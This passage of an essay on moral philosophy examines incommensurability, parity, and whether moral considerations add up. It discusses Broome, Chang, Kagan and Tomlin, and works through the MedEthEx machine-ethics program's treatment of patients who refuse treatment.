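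Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for real gaps. Suppose we line up musical careers from wretched to superb and compare each with the same legal career. The wretched ones are definitely worse and the superb ones definitely better. Suppose also that there is a real gap in the middle, where definitely neither career is better. The musical careers just above this gap are borderline. The legal career is definitely not better than they are, but it is unclear whether they are better than the legal career. Broome's *collapsing principle* holds that if it is definitely false that x is better than y, but not definitely false that y is better than x, then y is definitely better than x. By this principle, the borderline careers are definitely better than the legal career. But then they aren't borderline, so there can't be a real gap below them.

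The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle. He prefers to holiday in a large country, but beyond that he doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not large, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France, but France might count as better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way gives the contradictory result that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that his principle isn't always true. He still finds it plausible in ordinary cases, and he notes that Elson's preferences are contrived and don't include a real gap.

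Chang's chapter in the same collection raises a different objection. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the matter by deciding to call him bald, but deciding to call the legal career better doesn't tell us how the two careers compare. Some defenders of the vagueness view say the career question seems unsettled only because so much is at stake. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The teacher can declare a winner, but Chang thinks the question stays open even though little depends on it. Some teachers would probably disagree and say there was nothing more to find out.

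### Incomparable or on a par

If we accept the argument's conclusion, we still have to say how the two careers are related. Raz thinks they are incomparable. On his view, reasoning can show that both are worth choosing, but we then have to pick one by an act of will. This is the most direct reading of the argument, which has already excluded "better", "worse" and "equally good", and these seem to be the only ways two options can compare. Chang objects that a choice is justified only if some comparison supports it, so if incomparability were common, reason could not justify much of what we do.

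Chang proposes instead that the careers are *on a par*, which means they are comparable in a fourth way. Her main argument is the *chaining argument*. *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot, 2008) presents it using two careers that differ in salary and working environment. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for environment, while career B scores 5 and 10. Neither seems better, and a small improvement to one wouldn't change that. Now consider career C, which scores 1 for salary and 5 for environment. It is clearly worse than B, so the two are comparable. Suppose we raise C's salary score from 1 to 2. Chang thinks such a small change in one respect can't make two comparable careers incomparable, so C is still comparable with B. The same applies to each further step up to 10. At that point C has the same scores as A, so A is also comparable with B.

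Boot objects that these small steps can make an important difference. While C's salary is 5 or less, C is no better than B in any respect, so we can see that it is worse without weighing anything. Above 5, C has the better salary and B the better environment, so we have to trade one off against the other, and whether we can do that is the point in dispute. Chang answers that the chain should start from a career that already involves such a trade-off, for example C with a salary of 6. Boot replies that if this salary advantage is too small to matter, we can ignore it and still avoid weighing. If it does matter, we assume that we can compare salary with environment when we call C worse.

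Boot also doubts that parity would help anyone choose. If two careers are on a par, the reasons for the one we pick don't outweigh the reasons for the other, just as they wouldn't if the two were incomparable. Parity may still matter for other purposes, such as blocking arguments that reach an unwelcome ranking through many small steps.

### Refusing to name a price

Raz also argues that some goods depend on our refusal to trade them. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that someone who sees companionship and money as exchangeable isn't capable of that kind of companionship. In his words, belief in incommensurability is "itself a qualification for having certain relations". He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than the money, because it would mean that people who gave up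 companionship for money were acting against reason, and he doesn't think they are.

Elizabeth Anderson, who has developed a similar view, thinks that for something to be good is, roughly, for it to be rational to value it. On her view, if we have no good reason to compare two goods overall, the claim that one is better is neither true nor false. She gives three examples of how we can lack such a reason. Ranking all works of art by their aesthetic value would be dull and pointless. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim rather than rank the options. Someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, not which is worth more.

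Chang replies that we sometimes have to make comparisons that Anderson calls pointless. A museum with money for one painting, for example, has to compare works of art. She thinks few choices are like the Sunday afternoon. On the mother and the friend, she argues that two goods can be comparable without having some common property. Chang also objects that Raz makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

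Raz and Anderson explain why it would be strange to say a friend is worth 40 holidays. But a person can refuse to put a number on a friendship and still know what she would choose if she had to, and public bodies like the council often have to choose.

### What a gap does to a score

A single scoring function can't represent a gap, since one option's number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another's. Giving incommensurable options the same number doesn't solve this, because a small improvement to one option would then raise its score above the other's, which step 3 of the argument rules out.

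A set of scoring functions can do better than a single one. Suppose option A scores 8 on the first criterion and 2 on the second, while option B scores 2 and 8. We allow the first criterion any weight w from 0.4 to 0.6 and give the second the remaining 1 − w. One option ranks above another only if its total is higher under every allowed weight. A's total is 8w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 6w, and B's is 8 − 6w.

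| Weight on the first criterion | A (8, 2) | Improved A (8.5, 2) | B (2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

B scores higher than A at a weight of 0.4 and lower at 0.6, so neither ranks above the other. Improved A beats A under every weight but still loses to B at 0.4. Raz described this pattern. If a larger improvement raised A above 11 on the first criterion, A would beat B under every allowed weight.

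In the factory case, suppose the council allows any weight from 80 to 100 for the jobs. Closing the factory scores 120 and keeping it open scores from 110 to 130, so neither option wins under every allowed weight. One more job adds at most half a point to the score for keeping it open, so there is still no winner.

We can apply the same weights of 0.4 to 0.6 to Chang's chain. A career with an environment of 5 is worse than Boot's career B under every weight if its salary is 8 or less. At a salary of 9, it scores higher than B under some weights and lower under others. So on this model a small change in one respect does create a gap, though we can't tell from the arithmetic whether to call it parity or incomparability.

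Philosophers would interpret the range of weights differently. Broome could treat each weight as one way to make the vague word "better" precise. Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one, so he could treat each weight as a preference that a reasonable person may have. If the range reflects only our ignorance, one weight is correct and we don't know which.

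The last interpretation leads to different advice. If a correct weight exists but we don't know it, we can assign probabilities to the possible weights and use their average. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, the average is 0.5, and improved A beats B by 5.25 to 5. If no weight is correct, averaging gives us no reason to prefer improved A.

### Swaps that leave us worse off

A rule with gaps also has to specify what we may do when it doesn't rank our options. The economist Amartya Sen proposes that we may choose any option that isn't worse than another available one. But suppose we have improved A and are offered B. B isn't worse, so we may swap. We are then offered A, which isn't worse than B, so we may swap again. We now have A instead of improved A, which is better under every weight. If we then pay a small fee to get improved A back, we have what we started with, but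 less money.

Broome earlier replied that when we choose B over improved A, we also turn down anything worse than improved A, including A. We can change our minds later as long as we repudiate the first choice. Our choices would be puzzling only if we endorsed both at the same time.

Broome's more recent reply uses vagueness. In our example, giving up improved A for B is a mistake if the weight on the first criterion is above 0.48, and giving up B for A is a mistake if the weight is below 0.5. Every allowed weight is above 0.48 or below 0.5, so if we make both swaps, we definitely make at least one mistake, although neither swap is definitely a mistake. Broome thinks this is the right result. If there were real gaps, each swap would be fully permissible, and he finds no satisfactory explanation of what went wrong.

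Chang answers that when alternatives are on a par, we can commit ourselves to one. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Chang thinks that if the student commits himself to his mother, he creates a new reason to stay, which may make staying better than accepting any later offer of passage to Britain. Broome points out that the student might choose to stay without committing himself. Chang accepts this, and says that such a person may change direction even if he ends up with something worse than he could have had. She considers this freedom part of being a rational agent.

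That is easier to accept when people are choosing their own careers. If a council keeps changing direction, the residents pay for it.

### The sweetened lottery

The philosopher Caspar Hare showed that gaps also cause trouble when we take risks. Suppose we can choose between two tickets, and a fair coin decides what each gives us. "Improved B" is B with its second level raised to 8.5.

| | Heads | Tails |
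|---|---|---|
| Sweetened ticket | Improved A (8.5, 2) | Improved B (2, 8.5) |
| Plain ticket | B (2, 8) | A (8, 2) |

The sweetened ticket seems better, because it gives us an even chance of improved A or improved B, while the plain ticket gives us an even chance of A or B. But if the coin lands heads, the sweetened ticket gives us improved A instead of B, and improved A is no better than B. If it lands tails, we get improved B instead of A, and improved B is no better than A. So however the coin lands, we will have no reason to be glad we took the sweetened ticket.

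Hare thinks we should take the sweetened ticket anyway. Our set of weights leads to the same choice, because the sweetened ticket's expected score is 5.25 under every weight, while the plain ticket's is 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have reached little consensus on this.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a sharper conflict. Suppose one option is better than another exactly when it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. Then, writing each option as its levels on the two criteria, neither (4, −2) nor (−2, 4) is better than (0, 0). But a fair coin toss between them has an expected level of 1 on each criterion, so if we judge lotteries by their expected levels, the coin toss is better than (0, 0). This violates *negative dominance*, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if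 some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use this kind of conflict to argue against incomparability. They show that, given some plausible assumptions, incomparability makes negative dominance inconsistent with a weak form of ex ante Pareto, the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem. For example, if the two numbers are Ann's and Ben's well-being, the coin toss gives each of them an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 2, which looks better than no change. If it is, the toss is better for both of them, even though neither outcome is better overall than no change.

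Someone who believes in gaps must therefore reject one of these principles or one of the background assumptions. Our set of weights violates negative dominance. Suppose the council could adopt a plan with effects of (4, −3) or one with effects of (−3, 4). With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, neither plan ranks above doing nothing, but a coin toss between them does, because its expected score is 0.5 under every weight.

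## Whether moral considerations simply add

Suppose the council found a common measure for lives, jobs and promises. An additive score would subtract the same 30 points for breaking the promise whether or not anyone was dying, and whether the factory's owner had obtained the promise honestly or by hiding test results on the fumes. Several philosophers think that moral considerations interact, much as the vaccine doses and syringes did in the flood example, so no single weight is right in every case.

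### Kagan's argument

Philosophers often test whether something matters morally by comparing two cases that differ only in that respect. In 1975 James Rachels used such a pair to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's. Rachels concluded that if most killings are worse than most cases of letting die, something other than the killing must explain it.

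In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected to generalizing from this pair of cases to every pair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he thought this step relied on a hidden premise, that an act's moral status is "the net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. Suppose that premise is true. Let R be the score for everything the two cases share, and k the extra badness of killing. Letting the boy die scores R and killing him scores R − k. The difference is k whatever R is, so if k is zero in the bathroom, it is zero everywhere.

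But other pairs suggest the opposite. A driver is on his way to rescue five people from drowning. In one version he drives past a sixth person who is drowning somewhere else, and in the other he runs over someone trapped on the road. Five people live and one dies in both versions, yet most of us think running someone over is far worse. By the same reasoning, k must be greater than zero everywhere. Kagan argues that if the two pairs are equally good examples, the inference must be invalid for both, since otherwise we could prove a contradiction.

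He also asked why we should add the factors instead of, say, multiplying them. Suppose we multiply k by a number that is 1 in most cases and 0 when someone kills in self-defence. Killing could then matter a great deal in general but make no difference in cases of self-defence.

A defender of addition can reply that the pairs of cases aren't equally good tests. Smith and Jones both want the boy dead, and we may be judging their characters instead of their acts. If so, k could be greater than zero in the bathroom case too. Kagan's argument therefore shows that these comparisons need a premise about addition, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

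### Organic wholes and changing reasons

G. E. Moore had warned against the premise in 1903. He held that some things are "organic unities", whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives everyday examples, such as a knife and fork that are very useful together but much less so apart. He also discusses a moral example, inspired by Kant: it is better that virtuous people are happy than unhappy, but better that vicious people are unhappy than happy. One set of values that fits this view is:

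| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and takes away 2 in the second, so no fixed weight on happiness is right.

Jonathan Dancy holds a view known as *holism about reasons*, that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. If I then learn that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks I no longer have that reason. Similarly, if the owner got the council's promise by fraud, perhaps the promise has no weight, rather than a weight of 30 that the fraud outweighs.

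Moore thought that a part keeps its own value wherever it appears, and that the combination contributes the rest. Dancy thinks the contribution itself changes. A scoring function can't tell these views apart. If g is 1 for a virtuous person and 0 for a vicious one, and h is 1 for a happy person and 0 for an unhappy one, this formula gives all four values in the table:

v = 2 + 2g − 2h + 4gh

We can follow Moore and read the last term as extra value that arises when virtue and happiness occur together. Or we can follow Dancy, collect the terms in h, and say that the weight of happiness is −2 + 4g, which is 2 for a virtuous person and −2 for a vicious one. Both readings give the same scores, so choosing between them requires evidence other than verdicts about cases.

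A feature can also be bad without making things worse every time it appears. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy discusses Parfit's remark about adding to a population extra people who are worse off than the rest. Parfit calls the resulting inequality a bad feature but denies that it makes the outcome worse when it arises this way. An additive score with a negative weight on inequality would subtract the same amount however the inequality arose.

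### MedEthEx

We can test whether moral considerations simply add by looking at the verdicts of MedEthEx, the successor to JEREMY. Anderson and colleagues based it on the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy. When a competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, it advises the health worker whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

Each option gets a level on each duty:

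- **Avoiding harm** runs from −2, if the option will probably cause severe harm that the worker could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
- **Doing good** runs from −2 to +2 in the same way, for large losses and gains in the patient's quality of life.
- **Respecting autonomy** is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the worker believes is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that she believes is. The levels 0 and −2 don't occur, because she never forces treatment on anyone.

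A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear. The scale allows 18 cases, and the program learned from four. The verdicts on those four came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The levels below are in the order harm, good, autonomy.

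| Case | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For long-held religious reasons, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| 2. Because of a false rumour, a patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
| 3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
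| 4. A depressed patient refuses simple surgery on a facial growth that has ruined his social life | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

The program takes the difference between the two options on each duty, rather than adding these numbers up, and looks for minimum differences that are enough to make one option preferable. It starts from one training case, relaxes the minimums as far as possible without allowing an option the ethicists rejected, and then does the same for the next case. The four resulting clauses amount to a rule that a refusal should be challenged if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or give up a large improvement in the patient's life. A later program, *GENETH*, extends the method to other dilemmas and can justify an action by citing the cases from which it derived the clause it used.

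### Why no weights fit

Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights aren't expressive enough to capture how the duties relate. Their article doesn't print a proof, but we can supply one by doing arithmetic on their table. Let n, b and a be the weights for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. An additive score gives the ethicists' verdicts only if all four of these conditions hold:

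1. In case 1, accepting must score higher: −2n − 2b + 2a > 2n + 2b − a, so 3a > 4(n + b).
2. In case 2, accepting must score higher: −b + a > b − a, so a > b.
3. In case 3, trying again must score higher: n + b − a > −n − b + a, so n + b > a.
4. In case 4, trying again must score higher: 2b − a > −2b + a, so 2b > a.

Conditions 2 and 4 give 2b > b, so b is positive, and since a is greater than b, a is positive too. Condition 3 requires 4(n + b) to be greater than 4a, and condition 1 requires 3a to be greater than 4(n + b). So 3a would have to be greater than 4a, which is impossible when a is positive. Therefore no weights satisfy all the conditions, even if we allow a negative weight on avoiding harm.

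The proof assumes that the ethicists' verdicts are correct, which a utilitarian might dispute. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes a machine that would override a patient's autonomy on the rare occasions when his welfare required it. The paper also describes a related robot, which reminds patients to take their medicine, as if the robot simply added up the three levels. In case 1, a plain sum gives 3 for trying again and −2 for accepting, so someone who trusts that sum would say the ethicists were wrong about the religious patient.

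### Changing the scale instead

If we keep the verdicts, we can still change the scale. Suppose accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores +5 on autonomy instead of +2. Only case 1 involves such a refusal, so only the first condition changes, to 6a > 4(n + b). The weights n = 0.5, b = 0.75 and a = 1 now satisfy all four conditions:

| Case | Try again | Accept | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Accept |
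| 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | Try again |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Try again |

The additive score failed because of the scale as much as the weights. Oddly, the original levels count pestering a patient as an equal violation, −1, whether or not his refusal is fully autonomous. We could have left accepting at +2 and lowered trying again to −4 for fully autonomous refusals, and the result of the comparison would have been the same.

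However, the new score doesn't match the program's rule in every one of the 18 cases. When a refusal is not fully autonomous, would cause some harm, and gives up no improvement in the patient's life, the rule is to try again, but accepting the refusal scores higher, by 0.5 to −0.5. If the harm is severe, the two options tie at zero.

To match the rule everywhere, we need n > a, so that any harm justifies a challenge, and 2b > a, so that a large loss of benefit does too. Then 4(n + b) > 6a. If k is the level for accepting a fully autonomous refusal, accepting scores higher in case 1 only if (k + 1)a > 4(n + b), so k must be greater than 5. For example, k = 8 works with n = 1.25, b = 0.75 and a = 1.

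We can also match the rule without changing the scale, by keeping these weights and the original +2 but multiplying the weights on harm and benefit by zero whenever the refusal is fully autonomous. Then the worker always accepts such a refusal, and the other nine cases stay as they were. This version is closer to the reason Anderson and colleagues give for the verdict in case 1, that a patient should control what others do to his body. On that view, his death isn't a reason to challenge him, so his autonomy doesn't need to outweigh it. The additive score and the multiplying score agree on all 18 cases, though they rest on different ideas of how autonomy matters.

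### Interaction terms and finer criteria

Decision analysts have long had formulas for criteria that interact. Ralph Keeney, whose work with Raiffa underlies the council's swing weights, developed a multiplicative one:

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)…

Each u is an option's score on one criterion, from 0 to 1, and each k is the value of having that criterion alone at its best level. U is the overall score, and K measures how the criteria interact. Suppose a knife alone is worth 0.1, a fork alone 0.2, and both together 1. Then K is 35, because 1 + 35 = (1 + 35 × 0.1) × (1 + 35 × 0.2). If K is negative, the criteria partly substitute for each other. As K approaches zero, the formula approaches the additive rule.

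Keeney's formula assumes that we rank gambles on one criterion the same way whatever the levels of the others, so it can represent Moore's wholes but not the Kantian example, where happiness changes from good to bad. To represent that example, we need a less restricted interaction term, like the 4gh above.

Additive theorists often prefer to change the criteria. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks happiness is good for a virtuous person because she then has what she deserves, and worse for a vicious person because he doesn't. If we count 4 points for virtue and 2 for getting what one deserves, the sums are 6, 4, 2 and 0, as in the table. The council could do the same by scoring "keeping a valid promise" instead of "keeping a promise", so that a promise obtained by fraud would not count.

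Schwarz treats additivity as a rule for describing our values, not as a discovery about value. If our values don't combine by addition, he thinks we should reconsider what we ultimately care about. Critics may say that this only hides the interaction, since judging whether a person has what he deserves requires looking at both his character and his happiness. But people already use the idea of desert to explain their judgments, and it wasn't invented to preserve additivity.

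Whether reasons simply add is disputed. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* uses John Horty's example in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go running, but together are less of a reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose we should run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, but not if it is only one of them. Keeling counts each factor as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. For heat alone to rule out running, the weight of heat minus the weight of rain must be negative. For rain alone to rule it out, the weight of rain minus the weight of heat must be negative, and these can't both be true. Keeling accepts that an additive theorist can reply that heat and rain matter only through a more basic reason, such as discomfort.

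He thinks other cases are harder to explain away. A witness should say she saw the defendant plotting against the state only if this would be both honest and just. Someone who promised her grandmother that she would give money to the homeless should give to a homeless person if either the promise or kindness calls for it. In Keeling's model, the two factors must have equal weight in both examples, so when only one is present, the total is zero. We would have to treat zero as "don't act" for the witness and as "act" for the granddaughter.

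This assumes that the absence of a factor counts against acting exactly as much as its presence counts in favour. If honesty and justice each count +1, but dishonesty and injustice each count −3, the witness's total is positive only when both honesty and justice are present. If the promise and kindness each count +1 when present and 0 when absent, the granddaughter's total is positive when either is present. So the problem again comes partly from the choice of scale. Keeling rejects a related solution that adds a constant for or against acting. He also offers a case in which either honesty or justice is enough. If he is right about that case, no fixed scale for honesty and justice fits both it and the witness's case, and additive theorists need to find another criterion on which the two differ.

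### Putting the act into the outcome

Another way to keep one score is to count the act itself as part of its outcome. *Deontology*, a defence of prohibitions, allows for this in its description of consequentialism, which says that the best state of affairs "may include the act itself". Philosophers call this strategy *consequentializing*. James Dreier and Douglas Portmore have argued that we can restate most or all moral theories this way, by including in the ranking of outcomes whatever a theory treats as making acts right or wrong.

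A score can reflect the prohibition on murdering one person to stop a gang from murdering five. If each murder I commit counts as −10 and each murder by someone else counts as −1, I shouldn't commit the murder, because −10 is worse than −5. But suppose I know that I will murder five people next week unless I murder one today. My total is −10 if I murder today and −50 if I don't. To forbid today's murder too, I have to score it as worse than the five later ones together.

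These scores reproduce the prohibition, but they give each person a different ranking of the same outcomes, and that ranking may change from one day to the next. Utilitarians wanted a ranking that everybody could share. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) argues that some theories can't be put in consequentialist form if consequentialism has to give everyone the same ranking. Neither can theories that allow moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Among a limited number of options, at least one always scores as high as any other, so a rule of picking the best always permits at least one.

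### Fitting every verdict

Brown has a more general result about addition. Whatever values we give to complete outcomes, we can find criteria whose points add up to them. The method uses one criterion for each outcome, and an option satisfies that criterion if it is *not* that outcome. For the Kantian example, it gives these points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
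| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 4 |

A virtuous and happy person satisfies the last three, which add up to 6. A vicious and happy person satisfies the first three, which add up to 0. The other two outcomes score 4 and 2, as they should.

Brown argues that additivity in this sense rules out almost nothing we care about, because only complete outcomes happen. For example, anyone who is not both virtuous and happy must be only virtuous, only happy, or neither. A painting is different because we could cut it in half and hang each half separately. If its value lies in the contrast between the halves, neither half has any of that value alone, so the values of the halves don't add up to the value of the whole.

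We might object that Brown's criteria are a trick, since the value of the parts ought to explain the value of the whole. He replies that this is a separate claim, and that he finds it very implausible. But the explanation matters to anyone who wants a score to help with decisions. Brown's criteria have as many numbers as there are outcomes, and we can't fill them in until we know the value of every outcome, so we can't use them to work out the value of a new kind of outcome.

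The repaired MedEthEx score makes a more substantial claim than that, but it isn't strongly supported either. It fits four verdicts with three adjustable numbers, two free weights (since only the ratios of the weights matter) and one adjusted level. The program's rule has the same weakness, because it has one clause for each training case.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim imagine a company that could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy must count as −10,001 for the scoring to rule out the testimony. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people stand to gain. An additive theorist could answer that it doesn't, and use −10,001 in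 both cases. But that penalty is too small once there are 20,000 shareholders, so the theorist must either increase it again or accept that enough shareholders would justify the testimony.

### Two kinds of weight

Some recent writers still think of moral choice as weighing reasons but reject the idea that a reason has just one weight. Keeling notes that the philosopher Chris Tucker defends a "dual scale" model, partly to allow for acts that are morally best but not required. In this model, a reason has one weight for making an act permissible and another for making it required.

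Suppose you could save a stranger's life by losing an arm. Saving her might have a weight of 100 for justifying the sacrifice but only 30 for requiring it. Keeping your arm might have a weight of 60 for justifying a refusal and 10 for requiring one. The rescue is permissible because its justifying weight of 100 is more than the requiring weight of 10 against it. Refusing is also permissible because its justifying weight of 60 is more than the requiring weight of 30 for the rescue. A rule that picks the highest single total could allow both only if they tied, and then any small change in the danger would break the tie. With separate weights for justifying and requiring, both options can remain permissible after such a change.

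On Tucker's view, we could still add up the justifying weights and the requiring weights separately, and ask whether the weights within each sum interact. John Broome keeps the comparison with weighing but doubts a different assumption, that the weight of a reason has to be as precise as a number.

### What would settle it

Some additive score will fit any values we give to outcomes, so nobody can refute addition if its defenders can choose the criteria afterwards. The question becomes testable if both sides agree on the criteria and their levels before asking for verdicts. They could then look for groups of cases that no weights fit, like the four training cases. If such groups were rare, or disappeared when we used familiar ideas like desert or a valid promise, that would be good evidence for adding. If every repair led to another failure, it would be better to state the interactions between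 criteria openly.

The two scores that match MedEthEx's rule would also give different answers if we extended its scale. Suppose a patient in case 1 faces a long and agonising death, and we count that as 3 on the harm scale instead of 2. With accepting set at 8, the additive score is 4.25 for trying again and 2.75 for accepting, so the worker should challenge him. Under the score that multiplies harm and benefit by zero, she should still accept. Ethicists could say which answer they think is right, and why. A defender of addition could then raise the 8 to 12, but she would have to raise it again for the next such case.

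Agreed verdicts on ethical cases are rare. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* contrasts ethics with medical imaging, where pathologists can label each tissue sample as healthy or abnormal. Ethical cases rarely have objectively correct answers of that kind. Anderson and colleagues likewise say that their program can learn a principle only to the extent that experts agree.

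## Whether limits on adding up give consistent answers

Voorhoeve's rule includes a claim in the sum only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. This is easy to apply when everyone on one side faces death and everyone on the other faces a headache, but most real groups are mixed. Closing the factory, for example, would help both the two people facing death and the 5,000 people with headaches. Critics have built mixed cases in which limits on adding up seem to give absurd or contradictory answers. Prohibitions raise similar problems when nobody is sure whether an act will break them.

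### Which claim sets the standard

"The strongest competing claim" can mean the strongest claim on the other side, which Tomlin calls *Anchor by Competition*, or the strongest claim on either side, which he calls *Anchor by Strength*. He tests both readings with three harms: death, severe impairment and mild impairment. Severe impairment is relevant to death, and mild impairment is relevant to severe impairment but not to death. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment. Scores of 149 points for a death, 15 for a severe impairment and 2 for a mild one fit these assumptions.

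Suppose Group A is one dying person and Group B is ten people facing severe impairment. B's claims total 150 points and A's total 149, so we should save B. Then one person facing mild impairment joins A, and a billion people facing mild impairment join B. Under Anchor by Competition, the new claim in A counts because it competes with severe impairments, which raises A's total to 151. The billion new claims in B don't count because they compete with a death, so B's total stays at 150. We should now save A, even though B gained a billion people with the same claim as the one person who joined A.

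This violates Tomlin's principle of Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, which requires us to give equally strong claims equal weight in deciding whom to save. Anchor by Competition can even exclude a claim while counting a weaker one on the other side.

Anchor by Strength avoids this by comparing every claim with the same standard. But suppose a lifeboat crew can save 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. The crew sets off for the 100, whose claims total 200 points against the others' 150. Then it learns that there is also a dying person among the 100. Her death becomes the standard, the mild impairments stop counting, and her group's total falls to 149. On this view, the crew should then turn around and save the ten. This violates what Tomlin calls the Principle of Addition: adding a claim to a group can't make us less justified in saving that group.

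He also considers a rule that makes all mild impairments relevant if any one of them is. Suppose we can save either a dying person or a vast number of people facing mild impairment. We should save the dying person. But if we add one person facing mild impairment to her side, that person's claim is relevant to the equal claims opposite, so all the mild impairments count, and enough of them outweigh the death. The dying person then loses only because someone was added to her side. Tomlin fears that no rule can satisfy both principles. With several standards of relevance, equal claims can receive unequal weight, and with only one, adding a strong claim can disqualify other claims on the same side.

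Mann replied in 2020, defending Anchor by Competition as internally sound once we clarify its principles. Mann's account of reasons in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (2022) suggests how equal claims could count unequally. A headache can be a reason to help its sufferer instead of saving someone's finger, but when the alternative is saving a life, that reason is "disabled", meaning that it has no weight at all rather than being outweighed. The lone newcomer in A and the billion in B have equal claims, but those claims compete with different ones. This makes the unequal treatment less arbitrary, though it is still hard to believe that we should switch to A.

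### Dividing a budget

Tomlin's other objection concerns health care, where defenders of limits most want to use them. On Voorhoeve's definition, two claims compete only if we can't satisfy both, but a hospital can usually afford to treat any two of its patients. Suppose it has $1 million. One person needs a life-saving treatment costing $500,000. Forty people face severe impairment and cost $25,000 each to treat, and 10,000 face mild impairment and cost $100 each.

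If the hospital ignores every claim that isn't relevant to the death, it should treat all 40 people facing severe impairment. But the last $25,000 could have spared 250 people a mild impairment, and their combined claims outweigh one severe impairment.

The hospital could instead settle one claim at a time. It would first choose to spend $500,000 on 20 people facing severe impairment rather than on the dying person. It would then stop considering her claim and spend the other $500,000 on 5,000 people facing mild impairment. But that money would also have saved her life, so the hospital would be letting her die while treating people whose claims are supposed to be irrelevant to hers. Tomlin finds it unclear which procedure shows the dying person proper respect. Mann thinks the view's core principles extend to cases like these.

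### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton extended Tomlin's attack in *Always Aggregate* (2018). Hart's reply, *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, uses four harms to set out the problem: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Two claims at any level match one at the level above, so we can score the harms 8, 4, 2 and 1. A claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it, so lost fingers count against paraplegia but not against death.

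| Choice | One side | Other side | Save |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A: 1 death (8) | B: 5 lost limbs (10) | B |
| Second | C: 100 cases of paraplegia (400) | D: 1,000 lost fingers (1,000) | D |
| Combined | A and C | B and D | ? |

Suppose we save B and D in the combined choice. If the choice had been only between the dying person and the thousand people losing fingers, we would have saved her. So adding 100 cases of paraplegia to her side and five lost limbs to the other would make us abandon her, even though her side gained more people with worse injuries. Hart considers this result devastating for any view that leads to it.

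If we save A and C instead, we choose together two groups that we rejected separately. This violates *Weak Additivity*, the principle that if we should choose one option over another in each of two decisions, we should also choose the two chosen options together over the two rejected ones together. A council that scores each of its decisions separately relies on something like this principle.

Hart argues that no view with these limits can satisfy Weak Additivity, which is a bigger concession than Horton asked for. If we pair the groups differently, saving the dying person takes priority over preventing the finger injuries, and preventing the paraplegia takes priority over preventing the limb injuries. So A and C take priority in both of these choices, while B and D take priority in both of the choices in the table. Whichever side we save in the combined choice, we contradict one set of results.

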